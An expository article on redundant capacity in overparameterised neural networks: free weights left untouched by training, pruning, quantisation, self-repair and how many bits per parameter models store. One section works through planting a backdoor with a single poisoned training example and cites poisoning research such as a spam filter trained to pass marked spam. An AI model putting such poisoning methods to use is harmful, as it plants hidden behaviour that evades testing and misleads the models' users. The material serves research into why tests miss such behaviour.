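# Redundant capacity in overparameterised neural networks: security and reliability outside the test distribution

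## Background: parameters that the data leave free

Redundant capacity is any part of a neural network that can be changed or removed without reducing performance on a stated test. Engineers mostly care about it because it uses memory and computing time. It also raises a question about security and reliability, because if a part makes no difference to a test, the test gives no information about what that part does on other inputs.

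### Training and testing

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes a list of numbers as input (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say), multiplies and adds them in several layers with a simple non-linear step between layers, and outputs one or more numbers, such as a score for "this is a cat". A small network has a few thousand parameters, and a large language model has many billions.

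Training sets a network's weights. It starts from initial values, usually small random ones, and improves them using examples labelled with the right answers. One number, the seed, fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, so lower is better. The designer is free to invent whatever measure suits the task, according to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge. The training loss is the average loss over all training examples.

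Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, so a weight with a gradient of zero does not move. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and the same rule applies there.

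A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many different ways. Such a network can fit even arbitrary answers, so a low training loss does not prove much by itself. Developers therefore measure the error on a test set of examples held back from training. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* states the assumption behind this practice, that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same population. That population is the test distribution. Inputs that it rarely or never produces are out of distribution. For a network that reads hospital scans, these might be scans from a new type of machine.

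Under that assumption, the test error is a fair estimate of the average error on further inputs from the same population. Without it, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*, nothing follows about generalisation unless another assumption replaces it. The book's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes models that have excellent test accuracy but fail badly in use when the data change.

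### Three inputs, one of them always zero

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into two kinds using only three numbers from each. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. A positive score means the first kind and a negative score the second. The inputs x₁ and x₂ measure useful features of the picture. The input x₃ is the brightness of one corner pixel, on a scale where −1 is black, 0 is mid-grey and 1 is white. In every picture collected for training or testing, that pixel happens to be mid-grey, so x₃ is 0.

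Let the training set consist of two pictures: (1, 0, 0) with a target score of 2, and (0, 1, 0) with a target of −2. Let the loss be the average squared difference between score and target. The gradient for a weight is then the average, over the pictures, of 2 × (score − target) × (the input which that weight multiplies). For w₁ this works out as w₁ − 2, and for w₂ as w₂ + 2. For w₃ every term contains the factor x₃ = 0, so the gradient is 0 however large the errors are. Starting from the weights (0, 0, 5), with steps half the size of the gradient, training runs like this:

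| Step | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −1.75 | 5 |
| limit | 2 | −2 | 5 |

The training loss falls towards zero while w₃ keeps its initial value. Training on more pictures of the same sort would not change w₃. Switching to another loss that depends on the weights only through the score would not change it either, because the gradient with respect to w₃ would still have x₃ as a factor, and x₃ is zero in these pictures.

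Testing on the ordinary test set does not help either. A test picture such as (0.8, 0.1, 0) scores 1.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.4, whatever the value of w₃. The picture (1, 0, 0) scores 2, but the same picture with a black corner, (1, 0, −1), scores 2 − 5 = −3 and lands in the other class. A tester who thought of blackening the corner would find the fault at once, but the test set contains no such picture because the test distribution never produces one.

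Whether this matters depends on how w₃ got its value. If it starts at zero, it stays at zero, and (1, 0, −1) scores 2, just as (1, 0, 0) does. The spare weight is then harmless, as long as the corner's colour has no bearing on the right answer.

If w₃ starts at a random value, the seed determines how the classifier treats black corners. Any value above 2 moves the picture (1, 0, −1) into the wrong class, and any value below 2 leaves its class unchanged. Two developers could run the same code on the same data with different seeds and get classifiers that agree on every test picture but disagree on this one, without either developer having intended the result. This is a small example of what researchers call underspecification. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives the general result that, in overparameterised linear regression, gradient descent leaves the component of the weights that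 the data do not constrain at its starting value.

An attacker who can add an example to the training data can choose the value of w₃. The attacker could add a third picture, (0, 0, −1), with a target of −5. Its first two inputs are zero, so it adds nothing to the gradients for w₁ and w₂. The gradient for w₃ is now ⅔(w₃ − 5), so training moves w₃ to 5 from any starting value. The classifier then contains a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the black corner, which lowers the score by 5. Adding it moves any picture of the first kind into the second class unless the picture's score without the trigger is 5 or more.

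Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a general version of this for linear models. They also show that the best classifier trained with the poisoned example gives the same answers on clean data as the best one trained without it. They suggest that real data might leave such an opening in unused pixels and in attributes that never vary. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, illustrate the idea with a spam filter. The attacker takes typical spam, adds an inconspicuous mark such as a special character, labels the messages "not spam" and gets them into the training set. The trained filter classifies ordinary mail correctly, so its user has no reason to suspect anything, but it lets the attacker's marked spam through. Manoj and Blum describe this as "learning two classifiers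 in one", and they define memorisation capacity to measure how much room a type of model has for the second classifier.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, would have shrunk the random value of w₃ almost to zero, but it would not have removed the planted one. It adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, usually ½λ times the sum of their squares, where λ sets the strength. This shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. With λ = 0.1 and the same step size as before, w₃, which the data do not affect, loses 5% of its value per step and falls from 5 to about 0.03 after a hundred steps. The data keep w₁ from decaying to zero, and it settles at about 1.82 instead of 2. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that in any linear network the components of the weights that the training data do not constrain decay exponentially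 to zero, and that when the decay is very weak, what remains is the smallest weight vector that solves the problem.

When the training set includes the poisoned picture, however, w₃ also has an example that keeps it from decaying to zero, because weight decay treats malicious and honest examples alike. The weights settle at about 4.35 for w₃ and about 1.74 for w₁, and the picture with the black corner scores −2.6.

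### Free directions in larger networks

A dead input is easy to spot, but the general case is less obvious. Suppose we drop x₃, and x₂ equals x₁ in all the data, as with two neighbouring pixels that always match. The score is then (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the data fix only the sum of the two weights. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (−1, 3) give identical scores on every training and test picture, but on the input (1, 0), where the pixels differ, they give 1 and −1. Both inputs are in use and both weights receive gradients, yet the data leave one direction in weight space free, because the difference between the weights can change while their sum stays fixed.

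Krogh and Hertz describe the solutions as a valley in the training error. Every point on the valley floor has zero training error, so the training set gives no basis for choosing among them. In a linear network, this valley always exists when there are fewer training examples than weights. They argue that in a non-linear network that can fit its data exactly, the valley is curved and its floor has at least as many dimensions as the number of weights minus the number of examples.

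Language models contain a fairly close counterpart of w₃. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into fragments called tokens, and each token in the vocabulary has its own row of input weights in the model. Developers often build the tokenizer on a different, smaller dataset than the model's, so some tokens rarely appear in the model's training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that if the model keeps its input and output weights in separate tables, the input rows for these tokens stay at their initial values, or drift to zero under weight decay. Text that contains such a "glitch token" can cause garbled or invented output. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained in the models they examined.

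*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models that still have glitch tokens. In its example, a model mistakes "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts, but gets it right when a space splits the word. The paper counts any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or measure correctly. This definition is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, so some of the listed cases may not come from untrained weights. Glitch tokens are relatively easy to investigate because each row of weights belongs to one named token, which anyone can type in to see how the model responds.

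### The argument

The worry about surplus capacity generalises from examples like these. It has four premises.

1. Trained networks have capacity beyond what their task uses.
2. That capacity can hold behaviour that does not show on the test distribution.
3. Attackers, or ordinary training, sometimes put such behaviour there.
4. Neither standard tests nor inspection reliably reveals it.

Conclusion: good test results do not justify reliance on a network elsewhere, and they justify it less the larger the surplus.

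The three-input classifier meets the first three premises because its data and weights were chosen to meet them. It only partly meets the fourth, since anyone who compared its three weights with its data would wonder why one of them is 5. A large network has billions of weights, few of which correspond to any one feature of the input. Whether inspection can succeed there is an empirical question, and so is whether large networks meet the other three premises. A model trained on enough data might have little spare capacity. Any spare capacity might exist in a form that no attacker can write to, or ordinary training might nearly always leave it unused.

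The first half of the conclusion is well supported even without the premises, because a test error estimates performance on one population and guarantees nothing about another. The premises add a reason to expect actual problems and an explanation of where they would come from. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and therefore behave differently on other data, so standard testing is not enough to assure safety. Their argument does not depend on the size of the surplus.

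The last clause, "less the larger the surplus", is the most disputed part, and the toy classifier shows why. If it has k unused inputs instead of one, each with an independent random weight of typical size 0.1, and a picture suddenly sets all of them to 1 or −1, the unused weights add a random amount of typical size 0.1 × √k to the score. That is 1 for a hundred unused inputs and 10 for ten thousand, so a larger surplus does more damage. But many training recipes shrink the initial weights in proportion to 1/√k as the number of inputs grows, which keeps the random amount the same size for any number of unused inputs. With initial weights of zero, or enough weight decay, it vanishes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention that extra capacity may let models settle on simpler internal structure, which would reverse the clause. An attacker needs only one free direction, and it is not obvious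 how much a million more would add.

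## Kinds of redundancy and how each is measured

The first premise of the argument is that trained networks have more capacity than their task uses. Researchers support it with four observations: many settings of the weights compute the same function, parts of a trained network can be removed without hurting performance, several parts do the same computation, and the weights are stored with more precision than the network requires. A network can show one of these without the others, and they have different implications for inputs outside the test distribution.

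### Different weights, same function

A hidden neuron, or unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear step. The most common such step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

2 × ReLU(3x) + 5 × ReLU(−x).

Swapping the two neurons changes the order of the weights but not the function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and a layer of a thousand has more than 10²⁵⁶⁷. Rescaling the weights can also leave the function unchanged. ReLU(10z) equals 10 × ReLU(z), so 0.2 × ReLU(30x) gives the same result as 2 × ReLU(3x). Any positive factor works, so every hidden neuron has a continuous range of equivalent settings.

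These changes leave the output the same on every possible input, so they cannot hide any behaviour. The free weight w₃ in the three-input classifier was different because changing it affected the output for pictures with a black corner. A count of "free" directions in weight space usually includes both kinds.

### An effective number of parameters

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, provides such a count. It deals with models in which many weight settings give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to single trained networks. Let w* be a setting of the weights at which the loss has a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

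V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a positive integer. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out.

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with a loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. Each weight that the data constrain in this way contributes ½ to λ, so 2λ can serve as an effective number of parameters. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that λ is half the number of weights if the loss curves upwards in every direction. Flatter minima have a lower λ. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is only ¼. Dividing ε by 16 divides the disc's area by 16 but only halves the area of the region where the second loss is below ε.

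In the three-input classifier, the loss on the two original pictures is the average of (w₁ − 2)² and (w₂ + 2)², so it does not depend on the third weight, w₃. The low-loss region is a thin cylinder whose cross-sectional area shrinks in proportion to ε while its length along w₃ stays fixed, so λ is 1 and the effective number of parameters is two out of three. These values are the same whether w₃ is 0 or 5, so measuring λ on clean data can show that there is a free direction, but not what an attacker may have put there. If the loss also covers the poisoned picture, it constrains all three weights and λ rises to 1.5.

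*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculates the coefficient for a small network that has to represent six features in two dimensions. Going from an arrangement with five features to one with six fixes three more weights, raises the coefficient from 7 to 8.5, and lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048.

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. The estimator of Lau and colleagues works like this:

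1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the training loss there.
2. Take many small steps of gradient descent with random noise added, and with a pull back towards w*.
3. Average the loss over the points visited.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by n / log n, where n is the number of training examples.

If changing the weights barely raises the loss, the estimated coefficient is low. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have layers but no non-linear step, because theory gives their exact coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. No exact value is available for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they compared training runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero.

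Researchers have since applied such estimates to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, a network that scores other models' answers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that the estimator in that work had no reference for how far the noise may move the weights, and that nobody had separated its results from those of the Fisher information, an older measure of how much each weight matters. At this scale the coefficient is probably more useful for comparing models than for counting parameters.

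### Parts that can go

Pruning is a more direct test. A researcher scores each part of a trained network for importance, deletes the lowest-scoring parts and retests the network, often after a short round of fine-tuning to repair the damage.

The redundant parts can be single weights. By the late 2010s, several studies had cut the number of weights tenfold or more by deleting the smallest ones, as Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) recall in *Frivolous Units*. They study whole units in image classifiers instead, and call a set of units prunable if the network gives nearly the same answers without it. This is stricter than requiring the same accuracy, since a network can lose some right answers, gain others and end up with the same score.

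Finding the largest prunable set is computationally intractable, so Casper and colleagues deleted varying proportions of units at random. They measured how many units could be deleted before the predicted labels changed for 20% of the test images. They repeated this for versions of each architecture from a quarter to four times the standard width. In nearly all their experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units. The number of non-prunable units also grew, but more slowly.

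The parts can also be whole layers. Language models are mostly transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector, and a layer that adds little can often go without much harm. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to choose which layers to delete:

1. Fix the number n of layers to remove.
2. Run ordinary text through the model. For every block of n consecutive layers, measure the angle between the vector that enters the block and the vector that leaves it.
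3. Delete the block with the smallest average angle and join the ends.
4. Optionally "heal" the model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred million tokens of text.

The experiments covered models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, where guessing scores 25%. As layers were removed, accuracy stayed almost level and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This happened once about 45–55% of the layers had been removed from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. The headline result, that up to half of a language model's layers can be removed, comes from the Llama-2 models.

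Removing several parts of a network together can do more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that deleting layer 5, 13 or 15 alone from GPT-2-Medium, a small older model with 24 layers, raises its perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% or 5.4% respectively. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) Deleting all three raises it by 22.3%, more than the 17% total of the separate increases. Parts that can each be removed alone therefore may not all be removable together.

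### Duplicated computation

A unit can be superfluous even if deleting it greatly changes the output. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value u, and their outgoing weights are 51 and −49, so the output is 2u. Deleting the second unit changes the output to 51u. One unit with an outgoing weight of 2 would also give 2u, so the pair duplicates a computation even though neither unit is prunable.

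Casper and colleagues call a unit redundant only if its value is a linear combination of the values of other units in the same layer. A unit that computes something new can still be prunable, if the next layer multiplies its value by zero. To count redundant units, they recorded the value of every unit on every test image, calculated how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation, and subtracted that number from the number of units. In AlexNets (an early type of image classifier), some settings for the spread of the initial weights produced more prunable units and others produced more redundant ones, so measuring only one kind can miss much of the surplus. Networks that had memorised random labels also contained many such units, so their presence does not show that a network has learned anything general.

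Duplication can also spread over a whole layer. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied the last layer before the output in image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a simple linear classifier for a new task on a random subset of that layer's neurons, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the full layer. Their measure of redundancy is the share of neurons that can be removed while accuracy, averaged over five random subsets, stays at or above 90% of the full layer's.

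For ResNet50, whose last layer has 2,048 neurons, the results depended heavily on the task:

| New task | Share of neurons that can go |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 90% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds) | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 50% |
| Flowers (102 species) | 20% |

The neurons and their values come from the same trained network in every row. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons. They also found that a random subset of k neurons does about as well as the k directions in which the layer's values vary most, so most large enough subsets carry the main variation but lose the finer detail. They warn that removing neurons makes accuracy less even across classes.

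Language models have a form of duplication, called self-repair, in which the second copy becomes active only when the first is missing. Researchers measure it in attention heads, the components of a transformer layer that move information from one position in the text to another. They measure how much a head contributes directly to the score of the correct next token, then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and see how far the score falls. If the head contributed 2 points and the score falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5.

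*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied the method to individual heads of the billion-weight model Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of text. To reduce noise, it focused on the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied from token to token. Earlier, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) had reported that removing a whole attention layer causes another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been the obvious explanation.

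Self-repair makes deletion an unreliable test of what a component does. If deleting an attention head barely changes the output, the head may have contributed little, or it may have mattered and other components compensated for its loss. Someone who looks for a hidden behaviour by deleting one component at a time faces the same ambiguity.

### Surplus precision

Computers commonly store each weight of a language model in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits, which changes its value slightly. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, they lie 0.133 apart, and a weight of 0.5 is rounded to 0.467.

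Gromov and colleagues stored their models' weights in 4 bits while healing them. This reduces the space needed for 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 35, and each of their experiments could run on a single 40-gigabyte processor.

Researchers measure surplus precision by choosing an acceptable increase in loss, then rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss has risen by that amount. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. Models with higher estimated local learning coefficients tolerated less compression, and the relation between the coefficient and the number of bits was linear over much of training.

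There is a theoretical reason to expect some such link. Suppose a sender uses a model to compress and transmit n examples, and must first describe the model precisely enough for it to be useful. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the extra message length can be as low as about λ log n, compared with (d/2) log n for a textbook model whose d weights are all determined by the data. For the three-input classifier and a million examples, that is about 20 bits instead of 30. The idle weight adds nothing to this leading term because the receiver can give it any value.

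That works only if the receiver wants the same behaviour on the same kind of data. Like pruning, quantisation preserves the behaviour that the test measures but may change how the network behaves elsewhere.

### What layer removal breaks

Gromov and colleagues made the case for removing half the layers, but some of their own results complicate it. They tested the pruned Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Performance on both began to fall with the first layers removed. They suggested that the deeper layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning.

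Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For a few layers, deletion had little effect. Deleting certain others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, while the quality of news summaries mostly held steady. The positions of the sensitive layers differed between models.

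Shrestha and colleagues tested whether pruned models fail because they ramble or repeat themselves and never reach an answer. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer, so rambling could not affect the result. Deleting a quarter of the layers still cut average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%. Fine-tuning the pruned models on answers from the intact ones brought it back to 51.1%. In one of their examples, a pruned model sets up a word problem correctly but calculates 32 × 6 as 364.

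Training on the test's own kind of problem did not close the gap either. They fully fine-tuned pruned models on the GSM8K training problems and got these scores:

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

With more general fine-tuning, the same pruned Llama model kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks. Anyone who looked only at those benchmarks would have concluded that most of what the deleted layers did was unnecessary. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible. They worked mainly with a single processor and modest amounts of data. They also tested a public model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion more tokens. It still had serious trouble with simple arithmetic, though its developers had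 reported better results after further training stages that the public version lacks.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage to a model's ability to write answers. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half the individual weights of Qwen3-8B. They used only questions that the intact model had got right in two formats, first by writing the answer and then by giving the right option the highest probability out of four. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model still gave the right option the highest probability but could no longer write the answer.

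For questions the model got wrong only after pruning, the first token of the right answer still had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the pruned model instead of taking the most probable one, at least one was right for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. Some of the new errors were not plainly wrong. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which counted as an error. So part of the damage is that answers become less precise or the right answer becomes less probable. Smaller Qwen models more often also lost the ability to recognise the right answer.

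### The layers that look redundant depend on the test

Whether a layer counts as redundant can depend on the test used. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose layers for removal according to each of two criteria, perplexity on ordinary web text and performance on common-sense questions. The layers that were dispensable by perplexity formed a continuous stretch in the middle and later part of the network, while those that were dispensable by question performance were scattered. Seven search algorithms tended to choose similar layers when the criterion was the same, so the disagreement came mainly from the criterion.

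The measure used to choose which layers to remove greatly affects the result. Kim and colleagues removed seven of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Average perplexity on three collections of text rose from 10.3 to 21.0 when they chose the layers using perplexity, and to 166 when they chose them using common-sense questions. Yet the second model still answered 62.5% of the questions in six benchmarks correctly, compared with 75.9% for the intact model and roughly 38% for guessing. These figures come from the simplest search method and a single random seed.

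Even on one kind of text, two reasonable definitions of "equivalent layers" can disagree. Garcia compared a replacement test, which copies one layer's weights over another's, with an interchange test, which swaps the positions of two layers. Both measure how much the model's predictions change. Garcia then used each test to choose three layers to delete and measured the rise in perplexity:

| Model | Test that guided the choice | Layers deleted | Rise in perplexity |
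|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Interchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Interchange | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replacement | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |

For Qwen3-8B, the interchange test was clearly the better guide, although the 10.2% degradation comes from a version that picked layers close together. A version that spread them out caused 15.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests chose entirely different layers with almost the same degradation, so neither set can be singled out as the model's spare layers.

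Measuring the similarity between layers takes less computation but is a less reliable guide to redundancy. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, grouped layers with similar incoming vectors and removed some from each group. They caution that similar vectors do not mean that two layers perform the same function. Removing seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B this way, without retraining the model afterwards, raised perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles from 6.2 to 27.9. An older method, which removes the layers that change their input least, raised it to 63.4. Kim and colleagues got 14.7 on the same articles by deleting each layer in turn and measuring the effect on perplexity.

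Studies also disagree about where similar layers are. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) compared every pair of layers in thirteen language models and found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-neighbours as among neighbours. However, there are far more pairs of non-neighbours to begin with. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 26 of the 27 neighbouring pairs (96%) were highly similar, compared with 125 of the 351 other pairs (36%). Similarity is still concentrated among neighbours, but it extends well beyond them, and methods that delete only one continuous block cannot make use of that.

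### What this does to the first premise

Part of a network is redundant only relative to a test, so a complete claim of redundancy names the part, the test and the acceptable extra loss. The same holds for claims that the weights can be rounded. For example, "half the layers are redundant" is incomplete without the test, because layers that are unnecessary for one test may be needed for another. The only exceptions are reordering and rescaling neurons, which do not change the network's output on any input.

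The first premise therefore needs rewording. "Capacity beyond what their task uses" suggests that a network has one task and one surplus. That may be adequate for a classifier with a single narrow job, but a general-purpose language model has no complete list of tasks. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that, for most tests researchers have tried, a trained network has capacity the test does not use.

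The weaker claim is still enough for the argument, and it lends some support to the second premise, that such capacity can hold behaviour that does not show on the test distribution. The layers that could be removed from Llama-3.1-8B with little effect on multiple-choice performance were important for arithmetic. Deleting half the weights of Qwen3-8B lowered the accuracy of its written answers by 1.1 percentage points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili, so a tester who worked only in English would have seen little harm.

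But arithmetic and Swahili are abilities the developers wanted. They show that parts of a network that do not affect the results of one test can control behaviour elsewhere. They do not show that those parts have room for anything else, and may even suggest the opposite, since capacity that looks spare on one test is already in use on another.

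## How full a language model is

A large language model may have very little spare capacity if capacity that looks spare on one test is used on another. Developers train these models on trillions of tokens, often more than a thousand per parameter, so the models may not be overparameterised. Whether they have enough parameters to fit that much data exactly depends on how much information each parameter can store, which several groups have measured.

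### Bits per parameter

Memorisation is hard to measure in models trained on ordinary text. A model that correctly completes "seven times eight is" may have stored the sentence or learned to multiply, and its output is the same either way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How much can language models memorize?* by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from.

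Suppose each string has 64 tokens, each picked independently and uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so a string takes 704. Knowing grammar or the other strings does not reduce this number. A language model can be used to compress text, and it encodes a token with predicted probability p in −log₂ p bits. If a trained model gives every token of a string a probability of ½, the string takes 64 bits instead of 704, and the other 640 bits must be in the weights.

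Morris and colleagues added up these savings over training sets of increasing size. A model trained on few strings stores nearly all of them, so the total grows with the dataset. With more strings, the total levels off, and the model stores less of each string on average. For GPT-type transformers, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 of the 64-token strings. Training with 32-bit numbers raised the figure only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

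The study covered hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. As the datasets grew, the models memorised individual examples until their storage was full. With still larger datasets, they memorised less and began to generalise, around the point where test error can rise temporarily, as in double descent.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store and use to answer questions, which is closer to what people want from a model. They invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work, and the other five details were chosen at random and held about 47 bits of information per person. In the main experiments, a program reworded each biography every time it came up, so a model could not rely on the wording to learn the facts. Models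 of many sizes stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on bare triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with the object chosen at random. They looked for the smallest model that could learn every triple in a set after seeing each one up to 40,000 times. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This doesn't show that the model stores more than a fixed number of bits per parameter, because width determines only part of the parameter count. The model also has a table with one row of weights for every entity, and the table grows with the facts.

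Their largest experiment used 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, which amount to about 700,000 bits. The network had 4,617 weights outside the table, and the table had about 316,000. That is about 150 bits per weight without the table and 2.2 with it. Across their six largest datasets, the figure with the table included was between 2.04 and 2.19.

The table can also shrink. When Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, the width needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96, so most of the storage had moved from the table into the rest of the network.

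Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They were studying when small transformers memorise and when they generalise, and they kept their training settings the same throughout, including strong weight decay and dropout, which both work against memorisation. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and they counted only one random label per example towards the total. They describe the result as the storage achieved under these conditions, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

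| What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings, every token counted | 3.6 |
| Random triples, seen up to 40,000 times | 2.0–2.2 |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Random labels, with strong weight decay and dropout | 0.8 |

The figures differ because the experiments count different things and train in different ways. Storing a fact so that the model can use it to answer a new question probably takes more capacity than memorising a fixed string with the same number of bits. Short training and strong weight decay both leave capacity unused. Each figure is what gradient descent achieved with a particular training setup, so the true limit could be higher, up to 16 bits per parameter for a model with 16-bit weights.

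### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits each, eight billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, a model of that size, on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold about 0.002 bits per training token. If a model has a perplexity of 8 on its training text, using it to encode that text takes an average of 3 bits per token. At that rate, recording all 15 trillion tokens exactly would take 45 trillion bits in addition to the weights, roughly 1,600 times what the weights can hold.

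Such a model therefore cannot store all its pretraining data verbatim, although it can still memorise particular passages, especially ones that occur many times. It also cannot fit that data exactly, so it is not overparameterised for that data, and Krogh and Hertz's argument for a valley of perfect solutions does not apply. A few free directions remain, such as the input rows of tokens that almost never occur.

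A model can have too little room for all the data without being full. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides some evidence about models in actual use. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, from well-known ones to the founding years of minor institutions and the specialities of little-cited researchers. Across 93 downloadable models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

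A model's release date made no detectable difference to these scores, but on reasoning tests, new models often match much larger old ones. This is roughly what one would expect if better training methods let models store skills more compactly, but not arbitrary facts. It does not prove that the models are full, because a model may also lack an obscure fact that appeared too few times in its training data.

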